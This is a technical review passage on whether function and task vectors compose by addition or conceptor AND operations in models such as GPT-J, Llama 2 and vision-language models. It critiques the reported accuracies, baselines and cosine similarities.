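In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector was never worse than the direct one, and never more than 8 points better. Both vectors scored above 90% on capitalization and the past tense, but this is only weak evidence that they are alike, since two quite different vectors could both score that high. Their similar scores on tasks where both did badly are more interesting. The direct and composed vectors scored 43% and 47% on antonyms, 34% each on companies, and 13% and 17% on French.

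The simplest interpretation is that the offset from first to last hardly depends on the transformation in this model. The interaction term would then be small, and the two vectors nearly the same. But different vectors could also be equally accurate if both made the model select the last item almost every time and the errors came only from the transformation. Measuring the angle between the two vectors, or checking whether they fail on the same lists, would help decide between these interpretations. Todd and colleagues report neither for the list tasks.

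It is also too early to conclude that composition improves with model size. The comparison covers only three models from two families, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows no average gain from composition, while the smaller GPT-J does. The vectors for larger models also summed the outputs of more attention heads, so size wasn't the only difference. Todd and colleagues had ranked these heads by their effect on tasks such as antonyms and translation, in which the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. Heads that matter mainly for finding an item in a list may have been left out, especially in GPT-J, where only ten were used. Such omissions can't fully explain the results, because GPT-J's vectors for simply extracting an item from a prompt raised its accuracy well above the level without a vector.

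They also did not search for the best layer for each composed vector. A composed vector that does badly at layer 14 might do better at layer 10, and the best layer for the direct vector might be different.

### Failures of composition and failures of the vector

The direct vector's score helps distinguish a failed composition from a task that function vectors cannot capture, and the table has clear examples of both.

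In Llama 2 13B, composition fails on the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list. The model can do the task from examples (86%), and a single vector injected at layer 14 can make it do the task without them (73%), but the parallelogram sum reaches only 37%. The sum therefore lacks part of what the task requires in this model. French translation in the same model shows a similar but weaker pattern, with 75% from examples, 32% from a single vector and 12% from the sum.

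The wrong answers could show which half of the task the composed vector failed at, but Todd and colleagues don't break them down. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", an answer of "Rome" would mean that the offset had failed to move the selection from first to last. "France" would mean that the model had selected the right country but only copied it. "Tokyo" would suggest that the model had selected by approximate position, since Japan is second to last.

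For French translation in Llama 2 70B, however, prompting reached 84%, the direct vector 13% and the composed vector 17%. Adding vectors is very unlikely to have caused the low score, since the direct vector did no better. Selecting from a list is probably not the cause either, because Todd and colleagues note that the translation vector also performed poorly on single words in this model.

The scoring may explain part of the poor translation results. The dataset accepts only one French word for each English word, so for "advertisement" only "publicité" counts. In GPT-J, the translation vector strongly promoted the beginnings of "annonce", which is also correct. For "wolf", the model's answer with the vector was wrong, but the token that gained most was "lou", the start of "loup". Counting only top answers therefore understates the vector's effect. However, 84% of the prompted answers were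 correct under the same scoring.

The two vectors also scored far below prompting with examples on the past tense, at least in the smaller models. GPT-J scored 89% with examples but 18% and 29% with the two vectors, and the 13-billion Llama 2 scored 96%, 22% and 24%. GPT-J's past-tense vector was weak even on single words, which helps explain its low scores on lists. With antonyms, the list itself seems to lower accuracy. GPT-J's antonym vector worked on 48% of single words, but its composed vector for Last-Antonym scored 7%. This is weak evidence about composition, because GPT-J scored only 25% on Last-Antonym when prompted.

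Prompting may succeed where every vector fails because of timing. In a ten-example prompt, the examples come before the list, so the model can begin working on each item as it reads. An injected vector arrives at the last token, after the model has read the list without any information about the task. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that this order matters when models search a list for, say, a fruit. If the question follows the list, Llama-70B does the search at the end, using a small set of attention heads, but if the question comes first, it relies more on marking each item as a match or not while reading it. A vector injected at the last token can only trigger a search there, so it would come too late if translating or inflecting a word depends on earlier processing at the word itself. Nobody seems to have tested this on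 the list tasks, but it would be easy to do by injecting the vector at the items as well.

### Selecting and transforming as separate mechanisms

Todd and colleagues suggest that models locate a word by one mechanism and transform it by another. If so, a vector could change which word the model selects without affecting how it transforms that word.

This explanation fits the 70-billion model, where replacing "first" with "last" worked about equally well whatever the transformation, but it fits the two smaller models badly. All eight tasks consist of a selection and a transformation, so the explanation predicts that either all of them should compose or none should. It can't account for the difference between capitals, where the composed vector in the 13-billion model scored 36 points lower than the direct one, and companies, where it scored 16 points higher. To explain that difference, we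 would have to assume that the separation is incomplete in smaller models and varies between transformations, and nothing else in the table supports that assumption.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with pairs of tasks that do not divide into selecting and transforming, such as two transformations of one word. To show that composition works *because* of this division, one would need to find that those pairs compose less well under the same procedure.

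Other evidence for the separation is better. On their project page, Todd and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Variengien and Winsor that found that models retrieve information from a prompt in a modular way, with middle layers processing the request and later layers fetching whatever satisfies it. Sen Sharma and colleagues went further and moved the request from one prompt to another. They gave Llama-70B a list and asked for the fruit, then took the query states of the selected heads at the end of the prompt. (A query state is the vector that determines which earlier tokens a head attends to.) They put these into a second prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model favored the fruit in the second list 86% of the time. The heads found using object categories also worked for people's professions, at 84%, and less well for nationalities, at 50%.

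The model used largely the same heads to pick the only matching item, the first match or the last match, and to answer in multiple-choice form. When Sen Sharma and colleagues located the heads on one of these tasks and tested them on another, the heads scored 70% or more. So in at least one large model, much of the process of finding a matching item is independent of what the model does with the match, as the explanation requires.

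However, it does not settle the case of "first" and "last". These heads select by meaning and are nearly insensitive to position, and they failed almost completely at selecting a word that rhymes with another (4%). In the lists of countries, every item is of the same kind and only position distinguishes them, so a different mechanism must do at least part of the selecting.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also describe an earlier step, in which the model attaches facts to each item as it reads the list. For nationalities and landmarks, their transplants worked about 10 points better when the prompt primed the model to recall the relevant facts. This might help explain why capitals sometimes compose so well. If the state for "France" already contains "Paris" when the vector is added, the model only has to find the right item and read off the fact. A French translation or an antonym may be less likely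 to be there already. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is an obvious problem for this idea, because its composed vector had great difficulty with capitals even though its direct vector did not.

### How the scores could arise without composition

Todd and colleagues did not publish scores for the component vectors alone or for the list prompts without a vector. The missing scores matter more for some rows of the table than for others.

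Scoring only the first token can inflate results for plurals and the past tense. Suppose a model splits "accordions" into "accord" and "ions", and "accordion" into "accord" and "ion". Copying the last word unchanged would then produce the right first token and count as a correct plural. The Last-Copy vector could therefore raise the score on Last-Singular-Plural without any contribution from First-Singular-Plural. The size of this effect depends on how often the model splits the words, which the paper doesn't report. The composed vector's 53% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is hard to interpret until someone tests Last-Copy on the same lists.

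When the task is to name a product's company, a model that picks the wrong product from the list, or none in particular, will often still name the right company if a few large firms make many of the products. Todd and colleagues read the words "Microsoft", "Motorola", "Samsung", "Disney" and "IBM" off the vector for single products. Lucky guesses may partly explain why the composed vector scored 60% in the 13-billion-parameter model, well above the 47% for prompting. Tasks with single-letter answers have a similar weakness, since two words in a list may share an initial.

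The result for capitals in GPT-J is more reliable, since 60% is far above chance. First-Capital alone could still do as well if the model tends to use the last country. But the direct vector came from the same kind of list, also with capitals as answers, and scored only 15%. So a vector associated with capitals and lists is not enough to produce the last country's capital. This evidence is indirect, and testing First-Capital alone would be much better.

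A vector can improve accuracy without encoding the intended task. A related post, *The imposters among us*, extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B for moving a given number of months through the calendar, using examples with only a few different months. Injecting the vectors tripled the model's accuracy, and vectors from separate halves of the data were almost identical. Both results would normally be good signs, but the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, regardless of how many months it was supposed to move. The list experiment is less vulnerable to this problem in one respect, because many of its accuracies are high, not just higher than before. But where the composed vector scores 20% or 30%, it could easily be making the model do a different task whose answers sometimes match the correct ones.

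The parallelogram also makes a prediction that Todd and colleagues did not report testing. If the offset from first to last is the same for copying and for naming capitals, one can subtract it as well as add it:

$$v^*_{\text{First-X}} = v_{\text{Last-X}} - (v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}})$$

Word-vector analogies gave very different results when the questions were reversed. In GPT-J, the reversed sum would probably do badly on capitals because it would start from the direct vector that scored 15%. The test would be more informative in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the vector for the last country's capital, which scored 73%, could be turned into a good vector for the first country's capital, that would suggest that the poor result in the forward direction came from the First-Capital vector and not the offset. Testing the middle item of a list would also be useful, since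 "first" and "last" may be special positions for a model.

### Newer models

No study appears to have repeated the list experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results for composed vectors in this setting still come from GPT-J, released in 2021, and two versions of Llama 2, released in 2023.

Repeating it is not always straightforward, because some newer models don't respond well to function vectors even for single tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked in Qwen3 models on 14 simple tasks but had not yet worked on zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3, even with attention heads chosen separately for each task. Choosing heads this way would also complicate composition, because the vectors for two tasks would be sums over different heads. Yang and colleagues found that function vectors averaged only 37% over seven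 tasks when injected halfway up Llama 3.1 8B, while their own trained vectors averaged 83% at the same place. Halfway up is later than the layers Todd and colleagues used, which may partly explain the low figure. Still, a composed vector built from such weak vectors could fail for reasons unrelated to addition.

In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) ran six tasks from Todd and colleagues' data on six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B and Gemma 3 27B. They looked for directions in the hidden states along which the value for an answer is a weighted sum of the values for the query and for the separator before the answer. For antonyms, the weighted sum along the best directions explained 91–97% of the variance in five of the models and 86% in OLMo 2, compared with about 1% when they shuffled the answers. They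 did this arithmetic within each task and did not combine the vectors of different tasks.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, from the same laboratory as the list experiment, applies the parallelogram to words inside Llama 2 7B. With raw hidden states, the arithmetic mapped countries to capitals with at best around 50% accuracy. Applying a transformation called a concept lens raised accuracy to about the level of ordinary prompting. Hidden states evidently contain information that interferes with the arithmetic and can be filtered out. Whether the same filtering would fix a composed function vector, such as the one for capitals in Llama 2 13B, is an open question.

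Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest thing to a later test of composition with task vectors. They added two of their trained vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, one that translates a word into French and one that changes its gender. Both vectors transform the same word, and neither selects an item from a list.

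## Chaining two transformations of the same word

To turn "hot" into "froid", a model has to find an antonym and translate it. Both steps change the same word, which makes this harder than the list tasks, where one vector could affect which word the model picks and the other could affect what it does with that word. The most direct evidence is an experiment on GPT-J, in which averaging the vectors of two transformations worked less well than combining the tasks with matrices.

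### Three compound functions in GPT-J

Postmus and Abreu used the cruder kind of vector, the average of the whole hidden state at the last token over prompts with worked examples. They tested three compound functions, each built from two simple ones, and used GPT-4o to generate the input-output pairs. The only compound function they discuss by name combines English-to-French translation with antonyms.

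For each compound function, they compared four ways of steering the model. Two used a direct vector and a direct conceptor, both computed from examples of the compound function itself. The other two used only the simple functions, taking the mean of their two vectors or combining their two conceptors with the AND operation.

The combined conceptor beat the mean of the vectors on all three functions. On French antonyms it also beat the direct vector, although it was built without examples of that function. Postmus and Abreu plot the accuracies layer by layer but discuss only how the methods rank, so their text doesn't show how well GPT-J performed the chains.

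The rankings also imply that the combined conceptor performed worse than the direct one on at least two of the three functions. The direct conceptor beat the direct vector on all three, but the combined conceptor beat that vector only on French antonyms.

### What a conceptor does to a hidden state

The formula for a conceptor is the solution to a compromise. The matrix $C$ should leave the task's hidden states as they are, but it should also be small:

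$$\min_C \; \frac{1}{n}\lVert X - XC\rVert^2 + \alpha^{-2}\lVert C\rVert^2$$

The first term alone would make $C$ the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and the second alone would make $C$ zero, so the conceptor is a compromise between them. The forum post *A conceptor by any other name* compares it to the Wiener filter from signal processing, which lets strong frequencies through and damps those that are mostly noise.

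Postmus and Abreu got the best or nearly the best results in all their experiments with an aperture $\alpha$ of 0.1, which makes $\alpha^{-2}$ equal to 100. A direction along which the hidden states have an average squared size of 100 then keeps half its length, and one with an average squared size of 900 keeps 90%.

A conceptor rescales what is already in the hidden state, so its effect depends on the query, whereas an added vector moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. The conceptor can shrink the hidden state's component along each of the conceptor's principal directions, and the factor $\beta$ can enlarge that component again, but neither can create a component that the hidden state lacks. If a conceptor makes GPT-J produce antonyms without examples, the hidden state at the last token must already contain a component for it to amplify.

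The AND operation comes from two simpler ones. OR adds the two tasks' correlation matrices, $R_1 + R_2$, which amounts to pooling their hidden states. NOT replaces $C$ with $I - C$. As in ordinary logic, "A and B" is the same as "not (not A or not B)", and working this out gives a conceptor with the correlation matrix

$$(R_1^{-1} + R_2^{-1})^{-1}$$

If a direction is an eigenvector of both matrices, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, its combined eigenvalue is $\lambda_1\lambda_2/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is always smaller than either. The table shows examples at an aperture of 0.1, using invented eigenvalues of 900 for a direction that a task uses and 10 for one it barely uses.

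| Direction | Antonym conceptor keeps | French conceptor keeps | AND keeps | OR keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by both tasks | 90% | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| Used only by antonyms | 90% | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| Used by neither | 9% | 9% | 5% | 17% |

The second row makes the success of AND puzzling. If some direction in the hidden state makes the model produce an antonym, and translation doesn't use that direction, AND almost removes it. AND also almost removes whatever is specific to French. A chained task would seem to need both, and OR would preserve them. Postmus and Abreu defined OR but used AND in their experiments.

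There are at least two possible explanations. Antonyms and translation may have more in common than was assumed in the example, since both require the model to look up a word related to the query, and strengthening whatever they share might be enough. Or AND may be a mediocre way to combine tasks, and did better only because the method it was compared with was worse.

### Why the mean of two vectors was a weak opponent

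Conceptors were already much more accurate on the simple functions. Postmus and Abreu measured these accuracies in GPT-J, using the best layer and settings for each method. Mean-centering subtracts the average hidden state over ordinary texts.

| Function | Added vector | Added vector, mean-centered | Conceptor | Conceptor, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
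| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Capitalize | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

Suppose that neither method loses anything when it combines two functions, so that the model gets each step of a French antonym right as often as it does when that step is the whole task. If errors in the two steps are independent, the added vectors would succeed about 4% of the time ($0.205 \times 0.189$) and the conceptors about 31% ($0.521 \times 0.590$). These are not predictions of the real scores, but conceptors could score much higher without being any better at *combining* tasks.

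In the same table, an averaged hidden state produces antonyms only a fifth of the time and French translations even less often. A vector of the same kind is therefore unlikely to do well on French antonyms, which makes beating the direct vector less impressive. Comparing the combined conceptor with the direct one is more informative because both use the same steering method.

Taking the mean of the two vectors leaves the part $m$ that the tasks share at its normal size but halves the part specific to each task. Doubling the mean restores the specific parts but also doubles $m$. Searching for the best scaling factor $\beta$, as Postmus and Abreu did at every layer, therefore can't undo the averaging.

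This matters because the shared part lowers accuracy. Postmus explains in a bachelor's thesis on conceptors that a model's hidden states have a constant offset from zero, which carries no information about the task and dilutes the vector. Removing an estimate of this offset raised the accuracy of the added vector from 19% to 34% on French, while the conceptor gained only 2 points. For the compound functions, however, Postmus and Abreu describe averaging the original vectors without this correction. The parallelogram sum with a vector for copying a word would have been a stronger baseline. If copying has no task-specific part of its own, that sum contains every part at its normal size.

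Tuning may also have favored the conceptors, because they have two settings to search and an added vector has one. A larger search has more chances to find a good result by luck. But the same value of the second setting, aperture, worked well almost everywhere, so tuning it probably didn't matter much here.

Some correct answers may not have required both steps. "Impossible" is the antonym of "possible" in both English and French, so a model that finds the antonym but never translates it still gets this pair right. Scoring the antonym vector and the French vector separately on the compound function would show how common such words are in the data. Counting the wrong answers that were an English antonym or a French translation would also show how often the model performed only one of the two tasks.

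Even a large and fair advantage for AND would not extend to chains whose order matters, because AND is as symmetric as addition.

### Later work on language models

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, from May 2026, applies the AND operation to topics and attitudes instead of functions. It tested two pairs of concepts on Gemma 2 2B, with 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair. A question might ask what the government's top priority should be, with one answer that reflects both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. It measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

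The first pair was political leaning and sentiment, whose hidden states occupy largely different directions (an overlap of 0.19, where 1 means identical). Combining their conceptors with AND raised the probability of the answer that reflected both from 0.26 to 0.32. However, the answer that reflected only political leaning also became more likely, rising from 0.28 to 0.31, and the model did not choose the "both" answer more often. For the second pair, attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, the overlap was about 0.50, and the probability of the "both" answer rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

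The paper argues that AND requires overlapping concepts, which follows from the mathematics. But this experiment gives the argument little support, because the pair with the greater overlap gained 5 points and the other pair gained 6. Combining one conceptor with the negation of another had clearer effects. For abortion without LGBTQ rights, the answer about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

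None of this is chaining, because an answer can reflect two attitudes without either one being the input to the other. The test also didn't compare AND with a sum or mean of vectors, so we can't use it to judge whether Postmus and Abreu's result would hold in a newer model.

Elsewhere in the paper, adding a plain average of hidden states, Postmus and Abreu's baseline, produced repetitive or incoherent text in 58% of the configurations tested. Subtracting an average over random sentences from it before adding it reduced this to 30%. So the plain average poorly represents vector addition in this setting too, and a simple correction removes much of its weakness.

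The paper also gives an idea of how much tuning can inflate a method's results. In Gemma 2 2B, the best conceptor setting for political leaning moved the output in the intended direction on 74% of the 50 prompts used in the search, but on only 53% of 500 held-out prompts, barely more than the 50% for added vectors. For sentiment, the conceptor's success rate fell from 82% to 68%, but it was still higher than the 56% for added vectors on the held-out prompts.

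In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted a function vector for each task from examples of that task. They combined none of these vectors, so the paper does not add another case. They write in the abstract that "function vectors can be composed for negation cue extraction tasks", but they use "composed" to mean "constructed".

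Their results show a limit that a composed vector would also face. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. Injecting a vector for finding the negating word, such as "not", succeeded about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the part of the sentence that the word negates succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the answer format. The second task could be seen as a chain in which the model finds "not" and then works out what it applies to. If so, even a vector extracted directly for the chained task is unreliable, so the failure of a summed vector on it would be weak evidence that addition doesn't work.

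### Moving, recoloring and adding cells

The most precise measurements of chained transformations come from images. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored input and output grids and apply it to a new grid. They used DINOv3, an image model, to turn each grid into a vector, then subtracted each input grid's vector from its output grid's vector. They averaged these differences over a puzzle's examples to represent its rule.

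These vectors can steer a separate diffusion model that generates the answer grid. The model solved 10.8% of 120 unseen puzzles without further training, and 47.1% after training on each puzzle's own examples. When Haim and McNamee set the vector to zero in the model without further training, 88% of its answers were exact copies of the input. However, they studied composition only in DINOv3's vectors and didn't steer the diffusion model with a sum of two rules. Their vectors are also offsets from an input to an output, which makes them closer to the king-and-queen arithmetic of word vectors than to function vectors.

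To test moving and recoloring, the researchers started with a single colored cell on an otherwise empty grid. They averaged the vectors for each move over many positions and colors, and the vectors for each color change over all positions. For 458,496 combinations, they then added a move vector to a color-change vector and compared the sum with the true vector for doing both at once. In the early layers, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.999, and the error was 3–5% of the true vector's length. At layer 17, in the second half of the network, the similarity was 0.948 and the error about 30%. Sums with the wrong moves and colors had a similarity near zero.

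The vectors for moving and recoloring a cell depended on the other cells on the grid. When five other cells had the same color as the moving cell, the vector for the move had a similarity of only 0.239 with the vector for the same move on an empty grid. For recoloring, the similarity was 0.528 when the five other cells matched the old or the new color. A sum of vectors from empty grids therefore did badly on grids with five other cells, with a similarity of 0.646 and an error larger than the true vector.

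But when Haim and McNamee measured the move and the recoloring from the *same* crowded starting grid, the sum was again almost perfect, with a similarity of 0.998 and an error of about 5%. If they had measured the recoloring after the move instead, the grid in between would have canceled out and the two differences would have had to add up exactly. Because they used the same starting grid for both, the error shows how much the effect of recoloring depends on where the cell is. This is the interaction term from "What it means for task vectors to compose", and it is small here.

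Adding cells did not work the same way. Starting from a grid with one cell, they measured the effect of adding each of five others on its own, then compared the sum of these effects with the true effect of adding all five together. The directions agreed fairly well, with a similarity of 0.905, but the error was 2.2 times the length of the true vector, so the sum was roughly three times as long as it should have been. Each new cell apparently changes the vector less when others are already present.

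The agreement in direction is also less meaningful than it looks. When Haim and McNamee put the five cells in the wrong places, the similarity fell only from 0.905 to 0.887, so most of the sum evidently reflects the number and colors of the cells. A simple classifier could still recover an added cell's location from its vector 97.8% of the time, so information about position was present but contributed little to the overall direction. For the same reason, a high cosine similarity between a composed vector and a direct one could be misleading in language models if both vectors consist mostly of the shared part $m$.

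### Which chains composed

Moving and recoloring change separate properties of a cell, and either can come first. French antonyms are similar, because finding an antonym changes a word's meaning and translating it changes its language. This may be why they were the only function on which the combined conceptor beat the direct vector. In contrast, five additions of a cell all change the same property of the grid, and their sum overshoots. By this reasoning, capitalizing a word and making it plural should combine more easily than two tasks that both change its ending.

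Two transformations can commute without their chain being additive. One can add cells in any order and get the same grid, but their interaction term is large.

A vector's effect also seems to depend on the state it is added to. Moving and recoloring combined well on a crowded grid only when both vectors came from that grid. An English-to-French vector comes from prompts that show the word to translate, but in a chain the model may have to translate an antonym it has just worked out. If models do pass through an intermediate word such as "cold" (see "Whether models represent a compound task as separate parts"), the translation vector may be acting on a state unlike the ones it was extracted from, and a sum could fail even though meaning and language are separate properties.

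For language models, this is still a hypothesis. Three compound functions in one model from 2021 are too few to show how much of the result comes from the pair of tasks and how much from the steering method. A better experiment would use the same method on many pairs, some that change separate properties of a word and some that change the same one, with component vectors that all work well on their own.

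## Checking two or three attributes at once

*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) uses one method to test many tasks that combine conditions, which nobody has yet done for chained tasks. It adds task vectors in three models that read both images and text. Each compound task requires the model to check two or three attributes, such as color and material. In IDEFICS-8B, the plain sum of two vectors worked about as well as the direct vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, it did so on only one of two sets of images.

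### The tasks and the sums

The first image set, CLEVR, contains computer-generated cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors. *CLEVR* (2016) introduced it to test how models combine such attributes. The second set, GQA, contains photographs. Shi and colleagues defined single-attribute tasks on CLEVR for shape, color, material, size and position, which form ten pairs. On GQA they used only shape, color and material, which form three pairs.

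In one example, the prompt contains an image and the words "red cube", and the correct answer is "no". The matching single-attribute prompt contains only the word "cube", and the correct answer is "yes". Both answers would be correct for a picture of a blue cube.

They extracted task vectors much as Hendel and colleagues did, from prompts with three worked examples and a fixed dummy query, but added them to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. For two attributes the new state is

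$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

All three terms are complete hidden states, so the sum contains the shared part $m$ at least twice. Adding even one complete state had barely helped GPT-J. A yes-or-no task may require less information from the vector, because the query already names the attributes to check.

They injected the vectors into IDEFICS at layer 17 or 20, whichever worked better for the task. Each task had 200 test items, and the accuracies are averages over three random seeds.

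As a control, they also injected sums of two randomly chosen single-attribute vectors. Like the target sum, a random sum contains the shared part twice. It also often includes at least one of the target pair's vectors, because seven of the ten possible pairs contain at least one attribute from any given target pair.

### Pairs of attributes in IDEFICS

The table gives accuracy in percent on CLEVR, with the reported spread across seeds.

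| Attributes | Three examples in prompt | Direct vector | Composed vector | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, material | 92 ± 2 | 72 ± 4 | 90 ± 1 | 22 ± 3 |
| Shape, color | 83 ± 26 | 97 ± 3 | 76 ± 34 | 41 ± 2 |
| Shape, material | 76 ± 14 | 70 ± 11 | 71 ± 9 | 40 ± 7 |
| Shape, position | 80 ± 6 | 69 ± 39 | 67 ± 16 | 39 ± 7 |
| Shape, size | 68 ± 18 | 74 ± 10 | 67 ± 14 | 42 ± 7 |
| Color, position | 67 ± 18 | 63 ± 14 | 65 ± 12 | 43 ± 7 |
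| Color, size | 76 ± 27 | 85 ± 12 | 63 ± 24 | 44 ± 5 |
| Position, material | 65 ± 15 | 60 ± 12 | 61 ± 11 | 40 ± 6 |
| Size, position | 69 ± 24 | 44 ± 21 | 56 ± 32 | 37 ± 5 |
| Size, material | 59 ± 17 | 51 ± 13 | 49 ± 12 | 38 ± 6 |
| Mean | 74 | 69 | 67 | 39 |

The composed vector beat the random sum on every pair, by 11 to 68 points. On GQA it averaged 65%, against 62% for the direct vector and 26% for random sums. Any two pairs drawn from three attributes overlap, so every random sum on GQA included at least one of the right vectors. The random sums still scored much lower, which is good evidence that the content of both vectors matters.

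Composed and direct vectors agree less closely than their averages suggest. They differ by 9 points on a typical pair and by about 20 on three pairs. Some of this difference is probably noise, since three of the spreads exceed 30 points. The model's output is deterministic for a given prompt, so the variation presumably comes from the choice of examples. Each vector here reflects only three examples, far fewer than in Todd and colleagues' experiments. For shape and color, a spread of 34 points over three seeds gives the average a standard error of about 20 points, which is as large as the gap between the two vectors.

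### Did the model check both attributes?

Shi and colleagues did not report how a single-attribute vector performs on a compound task. A model that checks only one of two attributes can still score 75% if all combinations are equally common. Only the composed vector for color and material clearly exceeds 75%. Even prompting with examples averages 74%, so the direct vector may come from a model that often checks only one attribute.

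The random sums have the opposite problem, because their 39% accuracy is worse than flipping a coin. If the correct answers are all "yes" or "no", the model must often have output something else or been strongly biased towards the wrong answer. Without any vector, accuracy was 0% in most of the tests for which the paper reports it. So a vector has to get the model to answer in the right form before it can improve accuracy, and the composed vector may beat random sums partly because it gets the form right more often. Counting the outputs that were neither "yes" nor "no" would show how much of its lead comes from this.

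The results for three attributes raise a related doubt. Of the ten possible triples, Shi and colleagues tested four, again in percent:

| Attributes | Direct vector | Composed vector | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, size, material | 86 | 96 | 58 |
| Shape, color, size | 87 | 90 | 56 |
| Shape, material, position | 57 | 62 | 43 |
| Shape, color, position | 77 | 52 | 37 |

They take the first two rows as evidence that addition still works with more than two attributes. Yet 96% is higher than the composed vector's accuracy on any pair within that triple (90%, 63% and 49%), even though checking three attributes should be harder than checking two. A likely explanation is that each extra condition makes more descriptions false. If all eight combinations of three attributes are equally common, the correct answer is "no" for seven of them, so a model that always answers "no" scores 87.5%.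 A model that ignores one of the three attributes gets the same score. The random sums also did better on these two triples than on any pair, which fits this explanation.

Position doesn't look like a general obstacle to adding function vectors. In the four pairs with position, the composed vector averaged 62% and the direct vector 59%. In the two triples with position, the composed vector trails the direct one by 25 points in the last row and leads by 5 in the other, and the paper gives no spread for either. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* also had some success in combining spatial relations by weighted sums (see "Building a new relation from a weighted sum of known ones").

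### Two models in which the sum often failed

Shi and colleagues report results for the other models on five of the CLEVR pairs and all three GQA pairs. These are the average accuracies in percent, with IDEFICS on the same pairs for comparison.

| Model | CLEVR: prompted | CLEVR: direct | CLEVR: composed | GQA: prompted | GQA: direct | GQA: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | 80 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 65 |
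| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56 | 64 | 21 | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69 | 42 | 20 | 68 | 61 | 65 |

On CLEVR, the composed vectors in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA scored below the 37% that random sums reached in IDEFICS on these five pairs. The failure in Qwen2-VL is more informative, because a single vector could make that model do the compound tasks but the sum could not. The sum may have failed because it doubles the part the two vectors share. Injecting their mean instead could easily test this, but the paper reports only plain sums.

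Shi and colleagues write that the differences between models closely mirror how well they do with no examples and with a few. The CLEVR averages don't support this, because LLaVA did better than Qwen2-VL when prompted with examples, but its composed vectors did just as poorly as Qwen2-VL's.

LLaVA's direct vector failed on the three pairs without position (10–12%) but scored 81% on shape and position and 95% on size and position. Both high scores have a reported spread of zero, although results varied considerably between seeds elsewhere. A model that gave the same answer to every item would produce this pattern. If LLaVA did this, the same word is the correct answer to 95% of the size and position items. All three models had the same test items, so always giving that word would easily beat the composed vector's 56% in IDEFICS. LLaVA's figures need some caution in any case, because prompting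 on this pair is listed as 95 ± 13, which is impossible if the spread is a standard deviation over three seeds. Three accuracies that average 95% can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, since none of them can exceed 100%.

The good results on GQA also depend on the number of examples. For shape and color in LLaVA, using prompts with three examples instead of two raised the direct vector's score from 1% to 65% and the composed vector's from 24% to 69%. Ordinary prompting scored 75% with two examples and 71% with three. For the same pair in CLEVR, a third example lowered Qwen2-VL's scores, from 73% to 35% for the direct vector and from 50% to 18% for the composed one. Shi and colleagues cite the two-example figures when they describe Qwen2-VL's approximation as "moderate but stable".

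### How similar the two vectors are

Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the composed and direct vectors. On CLEVR in IDEFICS, it rose from 0.74 at layer 17 to 0.83 at layer 24. For random sums it rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

Much of the similarity must therefore come from what all the tasks have in common. The squared cosine gives the fraction of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At layer 17 this is 55% for the composed vector and 38% for a random sum, so choosing the right attributes adds only about 17 points. Subtracting the average of all the task vectors before comparing them would remove most of the common part and make the measurement more informative.

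The similarity is also lower than the additive model predicts. Let $u$ stand for the parts specific to the two attributes. The direct vector should then be $m + u$, and the plain sum $2m + u$. If $m$ and $u$ are perpendicular, the cosine between them is

$$\frac{2\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}{\sqrt{(\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2)(4\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2)}} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{3} \approx 0.94$$

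whatever their lengths. Counting $m$ twice can't by itself bring the cosine down to 0.74. Either the vectors contain a sizable interaction term or three examples are too few to estimate them well. Comparing two direct vectors for the same task, each from different examples, would show how much of the gap is noise.

High similarity wasn't a sign of success either. On CLEVR, the composed vectors in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 with the direct vectors, higher than in IDEFICS, yet the sums failed in these two models. Their random sums were also more similar to the direct vectors than those in IDEFICS, at 0.76 to 0.82. The shared part apparently makes up more of each vector in these models, which raises the cosine without helping the model do the task.

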